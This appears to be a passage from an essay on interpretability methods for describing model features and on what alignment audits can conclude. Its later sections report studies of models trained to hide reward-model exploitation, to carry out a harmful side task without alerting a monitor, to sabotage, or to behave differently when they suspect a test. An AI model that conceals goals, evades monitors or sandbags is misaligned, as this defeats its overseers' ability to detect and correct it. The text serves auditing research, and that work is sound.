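An NLA describes a whole activation, but the auditor wants to know about one component. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe a single sparse-autoencoder feature from its dictionary direction, without any example texts. They give the model a fixed prompt and change its activations at several positions in one layer:

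h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is the feature's direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α sets the strength. The layers up to this point stay frozen, so the direction keeps its original meaning. Training adjusts the later layers until the model produces the feature's known description.

The known descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions that language models wrote from the texts that most activate each feature. Meng and colleagues kept only those that another model judged coherent, specific and well supported. They then tested the verbalizer on features it had not seen, and a model judged whether its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's. With 12,000 training examples, the rates of agreement were as follows.

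| Model and layer | Features meeting the ordinary standard | Features meeting a stricter standard | Early dictionary entries meeting the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

With 48,000 examples, the first two figures for layer 16 of the largest model rose to 52.3% and 56.1%, and the third stayed at 80.5%. The training of these dictionaries favors the early entries. Results were better for larger models and worse for later layers.

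The verbalizer's description can match Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on activating texts and can have all the faults of that method, and the verbalizer learned to imitate them. When the two disagree, the verbalizer could be right.

The larger problem for an undescribed feature is that every feature in training and testing already had a description that looked good, so the agreement rates may not carry over to features without one. The verbalizer will produce a fluent sentence for the auditor's component in any case. But trying it takes her little effort. She can score the sentence on new passages like any other description, and if it passes, the claim that no description fits is false, regardless of how the verbalizer arrived at the sentence.

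### The part of internal activity that can reach speech

Instead of training a model to write, one can ask which words an activation makes the original model more likely to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure this with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*. If they change one number in an activation slightly, the numbers in the final layer change too, at the same position and at later ones. A table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer:

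J = average of ∂(final-layer activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ at or after t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens, norm is a rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that the activation tends to promote, immediately or later in the text, across many contexts. Averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in a single prompt.

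This gives each token a direction in the space of activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at a time, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

The part of an activation inside the J-space is small but has a disproportionate influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model silently choose an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They represented each item by the average activation associated with it and split this vector into a J-space part, which held 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top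 five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

Some of this influence on speech follows from how the lens works, since it looks for directions that promote words. The directions' role in unspoken reasoning is more surprising. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

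Pierucci and colleagues see the J-space as a concrete way to ask how much of a model's internal organization has direct access to words. Some of what lies outside it can still be described in words. Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires it to track the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions did not change where the model broke the line. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. "The number of characters in this line" describes the hidden quantity well, even when no numbers appear in the lens.

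The same is probably true of many features outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, only a small fraction of the dictionary's features aligned with it. The others were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping, which people can often describe from the texts that activate them.

The lens misses some content even when the model can express it. It has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept that needs a whole sentence may hardly show up at all. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is mostly noise. It also lists words without showing how they relate to one another. An NLA can write sentences, but the lens takes much less compute and has less scope to add content that isn't in the activation, because it only multiplies the activation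 by a fixed matrix.

The auditor can apply the lens to her component's direction as well as to whole activations. A readable list of words would give her a candidate description to score. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists that made no sense to them, and they don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or content that people fail to recognize. She could check for noise by recomputing J from a different thousand prompts, since a list that changes completely was probably noise. If the same words appear again, she still has to find out what they have in common.

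## Giving a feature a new word and teaching it by example

If the lens keeps returning the same puzzling list of words, the auditor may have no word for what her component tracks. The methods so far all look for a description in existing words. She could instead coin a word and learn from examples how to apply it, much as a child learns "dog" without a definition.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that interpretability researchers need new words for features. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar label can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment,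 in ways nobody has yet worked out.

They argue for less than their title claims. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length, but argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others. Without "house", we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin a word for something we can already describe, but the auditor has no description of the feature.

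### Words for length, variety and quality

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested the idea on Google's model Gemma, using varied instructions from a collection called LIMA. When a prompt told Gemma to ensure that its answer had a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, the answer never had that length. They replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained that word on pairs of answers, one with the right length and one without. Many more answers then had the right length.

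They trained a second word to mean variety. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different answers to each instruction, and training taught Gemma to prefer each new answer to the previous one when the prompt contained the word. They then tested Gemma by having it guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guesses find the number within ten tries with probability 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses varied much more and its chance rose sharply.

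People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these two words conveyed human concepts to the model. An auditor needs to learn the model's concepts, and a third experiment started from one of those. Gemma scored its own answers, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", and 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good" one. The new word worked with "not" although its training included no negations. But the difference is small, and people still don't know what the answers Gemma rates highly have in common just because a word makes Gemma write them.

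### Asking the model for a definition

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked the model what its new word meant. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model.

They first add a token w to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding e, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer, starts as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word such as "single". They then take 700 questions, add "Give me a w answer" to each, and have a stronger model write three answers that show the intended behavior. In the simplest version of the method, training adjusts e to minimize

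average of −log p(answer | question containing w)

and leaves every other number in the model unchanged. They got better results from an objective that also compares each answer with the model's default one. Since only e changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever w is absent.

In the next step, *self-verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues ask the model for synonyms of w or ask it twelve open questions, such as what w answers are like. Gemma had never seen a definition of w, but it wrote that the word trained on wrong answers stood for "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condenses the replies to the twelve questions into a single instruction.

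A model can invent a definition, so the last step, *plug-in evaluation*, puts the definition in the prompt in place of w and measures

share of the gap closed = (score with definition − normal score) / (score of training answers − normal score)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A definition that brings the average down to 15.8 closes 65% of that gap (27.1 of 41.7 sentences). The results for the seven simple behaviors on 100 new questions were as follows.

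| Behavior | New word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long text. They also worked for most of five more complex concepts, such as words related to islands. On four of the five, the new word did about as well as, or slightly better than, an explicit description of the concept in the prompt.

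The definitions were less reliable. The new word for frequent use of "like" reproduced the behavior fully, but its long definition closed only 32% of the gap, even though the behavior is easy to describe as "use the word 'like' a lot". A model's failure to define its own word is therefore poor evidence that the word is hard to define. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also suspect that Gemini sometimes based part of the definition on its own observation that Gemma's replies often contained "like", instead of on what Gemma said about the word.

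The score of 127% for wrong answers points to a different problem. That definition was an instruction to reply with things like a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters. This certainly produces wrong answers, but so would many other instructions. Plug-in evaluation shows that a definition causes the measured behavior, and two definitions with different meanings can both do that.

### Synonyms that only machines recognize

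When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the "single sentence" word, it suggested "lack", among others. They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its answers averaged 15.8 sentences, as mentioned above, so the suggestion was not the mistake it had seemed to be. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

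*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, adds that explicitly asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore capture something about the training answers that the researchers' own label missed, but it doesn't help a reader understand what that is. As Eklund observes in another context, someone can know how to translate between two languages without understanding either.

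The new words started as copies of existing words, which may explain some of the odd synonyms. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The word for short text started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Trying unrelated adjectives in the same prompt would show how much any strange request changes the answers.

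The auditor could adapt the method to her component. She would collect the model's answers to several hundred questions with the component strengthened, then train the new word on them, using the model's normal answers for contrast. If the word changes answers to new questions in the same way, she can ask the model to define it and test the definition. She should also check that the word activates her component, since it might produce the same visible change without it. If she suspects the model of hiding something, she should keep in mind that the model wrote the definition, which could pass the plug-in test and still leave out a rare case that matters.

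In another experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with this word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. People can understand the word's definition, but they could not reliably tell from reading two answers which one Gemini gives the higher probability, so they would have to check with Gemini each time they used the word.

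### Two ways of deferring to a machine

Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways in which a new word can depend on a machine. Suppose a machine sorts things into a category we don't have, and we introduce the word "gloobish" for that category. In *semantic deference*, the machine is part of the meaning, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the machine picks out when its red light flashes". In *metasemantic deference*, the machine only determines which meaning the word gets. If the machine is picking out a property P, "gloobish" simply means P.

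People already use words in the second way. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to mean elm, because other speakers know the difference. The word doesn't mean "whatever the experts call an elm", since elms would still be elms if every expert misidentified them.

Cappelen and Dever consider semantic deference too easy to be useful for most purposes. They imagine defining "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. This gives a speaker who knows no Greek nothing more than quoting the Greek would. Likewise, an auditor who defines "gloobish" as "whatever activates feature 3310" has only renamed the index.

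If "gloobish" means "whatever activates feature 3310", then any text that activates the feature is gloobish by definition, so the activation can't be an error. If the word means the property P, the auditor can say that the feature was active on a text that wasn't gloobish, which is the kind of error that Harding's misrepresentation test requires. The word could also keep the meaning P after someone retrained the dictionary and the feature began to respond to something else.

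It is unclear when metasemantic deference succeeds. Cappelen and Dever point out that deferring to someone may involve respecting them and believing that they know more, and these attitudes may not be appropriate toward an AI system. The way human words take on meaning from other speakers might also not work between people and machines. If the machine's contents come from causal interaction with other users of its language, people might acquire them by interacting with it for long enough. If the contents depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, people may be unable to acquire them, because the machine may be unable to take part in such conventions. The component may well have no content at all, in which case there is no P for "gloobish" to mean.

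### Whether a borrowed word represents the same thing in the same way

Eklund raises a further doubt about coined words in *Alien Structure* (2024), quoted in Richardson's *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026). Suppose angels have an expression that represents something in a way no human language can. We could say, "Let F refer to what their expression represents." Eklund accepts that F might refer to the right thing, but argues that F would not represent it in the same way. Similarly, we could let "A" mean that Socrates is wise. "A" would be true in the same circumstances as the sentence "Socrates is wise", but it would not display a person and a property.

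Richardson replies that how much a symbol displays depends on how we read it. We could let the crossbar of the "A" stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. Similarly, we could stipulate that F has whatever logical form makes the angels' expression a good representation. Richardson grants that this may be hard or even impossible in practice, and argues only that nothing rules it out in principle.

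On this view, people who borrow the angels' word still lack a mental ability, not a linguistic resource. They understand the word *indirectly*, because they know that it means whatever the angels mean by it. They may be unable to understand it *directly*, which would require entertaining its content when they hear it.

Even if Richardson is right, a stipulation would give the auditor a word of the right form that she can't apply. Eklund's objection also matters less to her than to a metaphysician, because it concerns languages whose structure differs from ours. A feature in a dictionary sorts texts much as an ordinary predicate does, so "gloobish" already has a suitable form. She still lacks direct understanding, which examples might provide.

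### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers have used chess to test whether examples can teach people something that a machine has learned. The chess program AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, all of whom had won a world championship title of some kind.

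Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a direction v in AlphaZero's activations represents it. To find v, they use the search that AlphaZero runs before each move. They compare the line of play it prefers with a clearly worse line from the same position. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t in the better and the worse line, they look for the v that minimizes

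|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …  subject to  v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The method needs no label for the concept. It requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the better line as in the worse one, and v should have as few nonzero numbers as possible. A v of all zeros would meet these conditions, so the calculation also needs a minimum gap or some other rule to exclude it. For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality. One pair of lines leaves many possible directions, so the method adds more inferior lines that branch off at later moves.

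The researchers also looked for the parts of the network most likely to contain something new. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that each set of activations occupied. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games occupied more directions than the grandmasters' games, so they searched there.

The candidates then had to pass two filters. For *teachability*, Schut and colleagues had another AI system, which did not know the concept, study example positions, then checked whether it got better at other positions involving the same concept. For *novelty*, the direction had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. At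 those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

One surviving concept involves a position where most players would continue attacking the enemy king by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as dynamic maneuvers spanning the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. The label would also fit many positions where regrouping is a bad idea.

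The four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that called for the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and finally tried to solve new positions. Schut and colleagues report, in what they call a preliminary study, that all four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples. The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

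Four players is a small sample. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse in the second round by luck, all four would have improved one time in 16, though this calculation ignores how much each improved. Practice could also have raised their scores, or they may have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often prefers a slow regrouping move to an obvious attack. To separate these explanations, each player could study half of the concepts and take a test on all of them. If players learn the specific concepts they study, only their scores on that half should improve much more than practice alone would explain.

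The concepts may also be less foreign than the paper's term "machine-unique knowledge" suggests. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that conflict with traditional principles. A player might eventually be able to write down when each combination works. The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games people have played, so it doesn't test whether people could express the concepts.

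### Testing what a learner has grasped

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models teach people how the models work, through conversations in which the model keeps track of what each person knows and adapts its explanations. A model could, for example, introduce a chess concept under an invented name, set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about the concept. The goal is for the person to form a better mental model of the machine. A learner can think she understands a concept and be wrong, but if her mental model is better, she should be able to predict what the machine will do in cases she hasn't seen.

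The auditor could study 200 passages with labels showing where her component is active, then judge 40 new passages, half of them active. Someone who guesses will get at least 30 right about once in 900 attempts. The new passages should come from other topics, and the inactive ones should closely resemble the active ones. Otherwise she may learn only a cue such as the word "wait", as many supposed reasoning features turned out to track such cues. Another person could study the same passages with shuffled labels, to show how well people do without any pattern to learn.

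Writing passages is a harder test than judging them. If the component is active on one token in 2,000, a random 32-token passage has less than a 2% chance of activating it. An auditor who can write 20 passages on new topics, most of which activate the component, has learned something about it, even if she can't put it into words. She can score this test by running the network on her passages, so she doesn't need anyone who already understands the concept. She can also predict how the output will change when she removes the component.

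Conversation makes such results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues point out that the person's replies are part of the method, so two people never receive quite the same lesson. Language models could partly replace human learners, but a model might already share the concept that people lack. Kim and colleagues also say that teaching by conversation may be unsuitable for a model that might deceive its user. Labeled passages avoid part of this problem because the auditor reads the labels from the component instead of relying on what the model tells her.

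### Features in models of proteins and genomes

Biology has a similar problem with missing names. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. Researchers often name a feature in such a model by comparing the places where it is active with a database of known functional patterns, called motifs. But these databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 one major database, ELM, contained only about 350 motifs. Identifying a motif is slow because biologists have to find regions with the same function in several proteins and align them.

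Suppose a dictionary for a protein model has 10,000 features. Even if each of the 350 motifs had its own feature, 9,650 features would match no entry in ELM. Some would match other databases, such as those for larger protein structures. Others might correspond to motifs that nobody has catalogued, or to nothing of biological interest. The lack of an ELM entry doesn't distinguish these cases. MotifAE searches for motifs without starting from the known ones, because methods trained on a database inherit its gaps.

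Biologists can test an unmatched feature in ways that have no close equivalent for text. If the feature is active on the same short pattern in many proteins, they can change the amino acids in that pattern and measure whether the protein still folds, binds or catalyzes its reaction. A consistent loss of one function would suggest a description of the feature. People would already understand that function and would only have been unaware that this pattern performed it.

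A match with a database also needs testing on new cases. In Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, researchers linked one feature to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some it was active in exactly the right regions, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. The name "prophage" is useful, but relying on it would lead to wrong predictions in some genomes.

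### Undescribed, not undescribable

Suppose the auditor passes both tests and can reliably say which new passages are gloobish. She then has good evidence that her component can be described, although nobody had described it before. People can grasp the pattern, and if they teach the word to one another, "gloobish" becomes part of a human language. A second reader who has learned the word can predict the component's activity from the description "gloobish text".

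This doesn't refute every no-description claim. For example, it could still be true that no text of at most 50 existing English words predicts the feature well. People can learn to recognize a face or a singer's voice from examples without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. The auditor's skill might be like this. She would then be able to detect the feature but not describe it, and other people would have to learn it from examples too. But a learner who can sort the passages can also test explanations against her own judgments, and she may notice what she is responding to.

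Failure to learn from examples shows much less than success does. For example, people might study hundreds of passages without noticing that a component depends on the number of commas. A learner may also need more examples, better ones or more background knowledge. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players partly because they were more likely to be able to learn the concepts.

For the same reason, the chess result can't show that people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. Some of the 97.6% of candidates that failed the teachability test may have been noise, but others may have been real concepts that another AI system could not learn from the examples it received. The grandmasters saw none of these candidates, so their success is evidence only about the small share that passed.

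## What an audit can conclude when some features are undescribed

By the time an auditor writes her report, she may have learned to recognize a few strange features, but most of a large dictionary will probably still be undescribed. This matters little if she wants to report that the model has a dangerous feature, but a great deal if she wants to report that it has none.

### Finding a feature and ruling one out

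"This model has a feature that does X" is a claim about one feature. To support it, the auditor needs to find a feature that passes the tests for existence and show evidence that it does X. Her finding is valid even if she knows nothing about the rest of the model.

The claim "This model has no feature that does X" covers every feature the network uses, including any missing from the dictionary. A dictionary can lack most of the network's features. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features, three types recovered fewer than a tenth of those features.

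The claim also requires a category X that fits the distinctions the model makes. Suppose the auditor looks for a deception feature, and the model has a component that is active whenever the reader can't check a statement. It is active on some lies but also on honest guesses and prophecies in novels, so it predicts deception badly and she rejects it. Her report that the model has no deception feature might then be correct, even though this component makes the model lie when nobody can check.

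Pierucci and colleagues call this a problem of *construct completeness*. Researchers test models for deception, power seeking and deliberate underperformance because they can define these behaviors and build scenarios around them. But a good description of a model's behavior may not match how its computation is organized. For example, a utility function can summarize a model's choices without identifying what inside the model produces them. Pierucci and colleagues want to keep the familiar categories and also search for components that predict actions, including ones nobody can name. Nobody knows how often the familiar categories miss a dangerous distinction.

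### Testing a random sample

An auditor who can't test every undescribed feature can test some of them. Suppose a dictionary contains a million, and she draws 300 at random. She strengthens and removes each one on prompts where the model could do damage, and finds no link to harm. If a share p of all the features were linked to harm, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

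p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the features, or 10,000 in a million, are linked to harm. That could still be a lot of harmful features, and lowering the limit takes far more work.

| Number of harmful features she wants to rule out | Features she must test without finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 300 |
| 1,000 or more | about 3,000 |
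| 100 or more | about 29,500 |
| 10 or more | about 259,000 |
| Even one | 950,000 |

These numbers assume that the harm test never misses a harmful feature. If it detects only a share s of them, the upper bound becomes roughly 1%/s. A test that catches 70% gives a bound of about 1.4%, or 14,000 features, and one that catches 10% gives a bound of about 100,000. A test that catches none gives no bound, however many features she samples.

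If the test wrongly flags 1% of harmless features, the chance of no alarms among 300 of them is only about 5%. An auditor who gets no alarms has therefore probably set a strict threshold, which misses more of the harmful features.

For undescribed features, s is especially hard to estimate because an auditor who doesn't know what a feature responds to can't choose the situations in which it would matter. Artificially strengthening the feature helps only if the prompt creates a situation where the feature could cause harm. The bound also covers only single features in this dictionary. It doesn't cover features that the autoencoder missed or harm that needs two features at once (a million features form about 500 billion pairs).

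She could instead test the 300 features that look most suspicious, such as those that are unusually active when the model handles passwords. This may well be a better way to find a harmful feature. But if she finds nothing, she can't calculate a bound for the rest, because the sample wasn't random.

### Auditing games

Researchers need a model with a known problem to measure how often an auditing method misses problems. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed the *auditing game* for this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trains a hidden problem into a model, and auditors who don't know what the problem is try to find it.

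The target in the best-known game is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which its makers trained in two stages, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. They first trained it on texts that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, and noticing the habits alone is not enough.

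Anthropic gave this model to teams of human researchers. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says human investigators could identify the concerning behavior and trace it to its root cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say success in the earlier work depended on access to the training data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the game as evidence that testers who see only a model's outputs fail when the model has been trained to resist them.

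Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. When many agents ran in parallel and another process combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

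How often auditors find a planted problem depends heavily on how well its makers hid it. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviors. One of the three it missed was passive underperformance on research, which is easy to confuse with ordinary weakness. In another exercise, a person working with an agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but Anthropic hadn't trained those three to hide. Of the major exercises listed in Anthropic's risk report, only the game with the 52 biases used a model extensively optimized to be hard to expose.

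### Winning without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the same task without access to the training data. Some agents could use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into English text. The researchers trained the NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text, which contained none of the invented documents. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

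In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and applied the NLA across the response. Some of the resulting texts described the behavior as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agent. An earlier sparse autoencoder had helped agents win only when its training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching them.

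Two choices made the NLA's task easier. First, the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias in this model. Explanations from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but didn't mention reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for can't choose the layer this way. Second, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the documents. This is less of a concern because auditors would do the same with a real model.

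A success rate of 13% is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If the runs are independent, 22 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. In the game, another model grades each report against a rubric based on the known answer, but a real auditor would have to work out which three or so of the 22 reports were right. If all 22 runs found nothing, the odds that the audited model has such an objective would fall by a factor of about 20. But the runs use the same model and tools, so they could all miss for the same reason, in which case 22 failures would be little more evidence than one.

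### What planted objectives leave untested

Every objective in these games was described in text before the model acquired it. The target model read English descriptions of the 52 biases during training, so when an NLA text named the Oxford study, the model had already learned that phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as drawing out knowledge that the model had but didn't state unprompted. If a model developed an objective during training without reading any description of it, there might be no such phrase to draw out.

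Other methods tested on the same biases have the same advantage. *Split Personality Training* adds a second, "honest" persona that has access to the model's internal states and reports on the model's behavior. On a Llama version of the target, it detected concealed exploitation of the biases with 96% accuracy and could identify which bias the model was exploiting. *Diff Mining* (2026) produces a list of words and compares them with the planted biases. For example, it matches "aluminum" to a bias about chemical elements. Someone without the list of biases would have had to guess what "aluminum" meant. AuditBench, a benchmark from Anthropic, contains 56 models with hidden behaviors, but people chose and implanted those behaviors too.

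These games therefore measure how well auditors find problems that people can describe. They don't show how well auditors would find problems no one has described, and they can't test features that people can't describe.

Researchers could make a game that comes closer. They could pick an undescribed feature from one model's dictionary and train a second model to skip a security check whenever that feature would be active on the same text. They could find the correct answer for any text by running the first model on it, but they would have no description of the rule. An auditor would win by predicting when the second model skips the check on new texts. This would test whether she can find and use a feature that nobody has described. The feature might still turn out to have a simple description, like the odd number of commas.

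### How Anthropic ruled out a hidden goal

An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, but a developer can still argue that a problem is absent. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, for example, and concluded in its risk report that the evidence rules out dangerous coherent misaligned goals "with high but not perfect confidence".

Anthropic based this conclusion on several kinds of evidence rather than on a survey of the model's features. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying the model in isolation. The evidence includes how the model was trained, how similar it is to earlier models, how it behaved in tests and early use, and how well it can hide things. In one test of concealment, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor.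 The model succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its written reasoning. A model that fails this often would probably have revealed a hidden goal somewhere in thousands of conversations. This argument gets weaker as models get better at concealment.

Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks looking inside the model. Anthropic considers it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught a coherent goal active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not consider this likely for misalignment that appears only in contexts they didn't study.

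Suppose researchers examine 300 independent contexts and have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a goal when it is active. If the goal is active in 20% of contexts, the chance of missing it every time is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If it is active in one context in 100,000, the chance of missing it is about 99.97%. An auditor can therefore sometimes rule out a widespread goal without covering every feature, but the same audit would probably miss a backdoor that needs a rare trigger. In its report, Anthropic assumes that the model may have some rare, context-dependent forms of misalignment that nobody has discovered.

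This reasoning still assumes that a researcher would recognize the goal on seeing it. If the goal involved a distinction that people don't make, the researcher's chance of noticing it might be far below one in ten, even if it were active everywhere. The behavioral tests reduce this problem but don't remove it, because people also have to recognize the resulting behavior as harmful.

### The suspicion of being tested

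All of Anthropic's behavioral evidence would be weaker if the model behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. To investigate this, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) takes the model's activations for "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user," subtracts its activations for a similar sentence that does not mention testing, and inhibits the resulting direction during the automated behavioral tests. Its controls are directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

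Inhibiting the "testing" direction led to a moderate increase in misbehavior, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The controls had much smaller effects, but so did the other directions meant to capture awareness of being tested. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would also consider this in real use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that finding out which is right shouldn't be very difficult.

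NLAs gave a more direct reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, produced an NLA text for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the texts showed awareness of a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions in coding, 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The model never voiced its suspicion in the coding tests.

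These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled and are not the model's own estimates of whether it is being tested. If one text in a thousand were wrongly judged to show awareness, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because each response has 50 chances to be misjudged. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of conversations.

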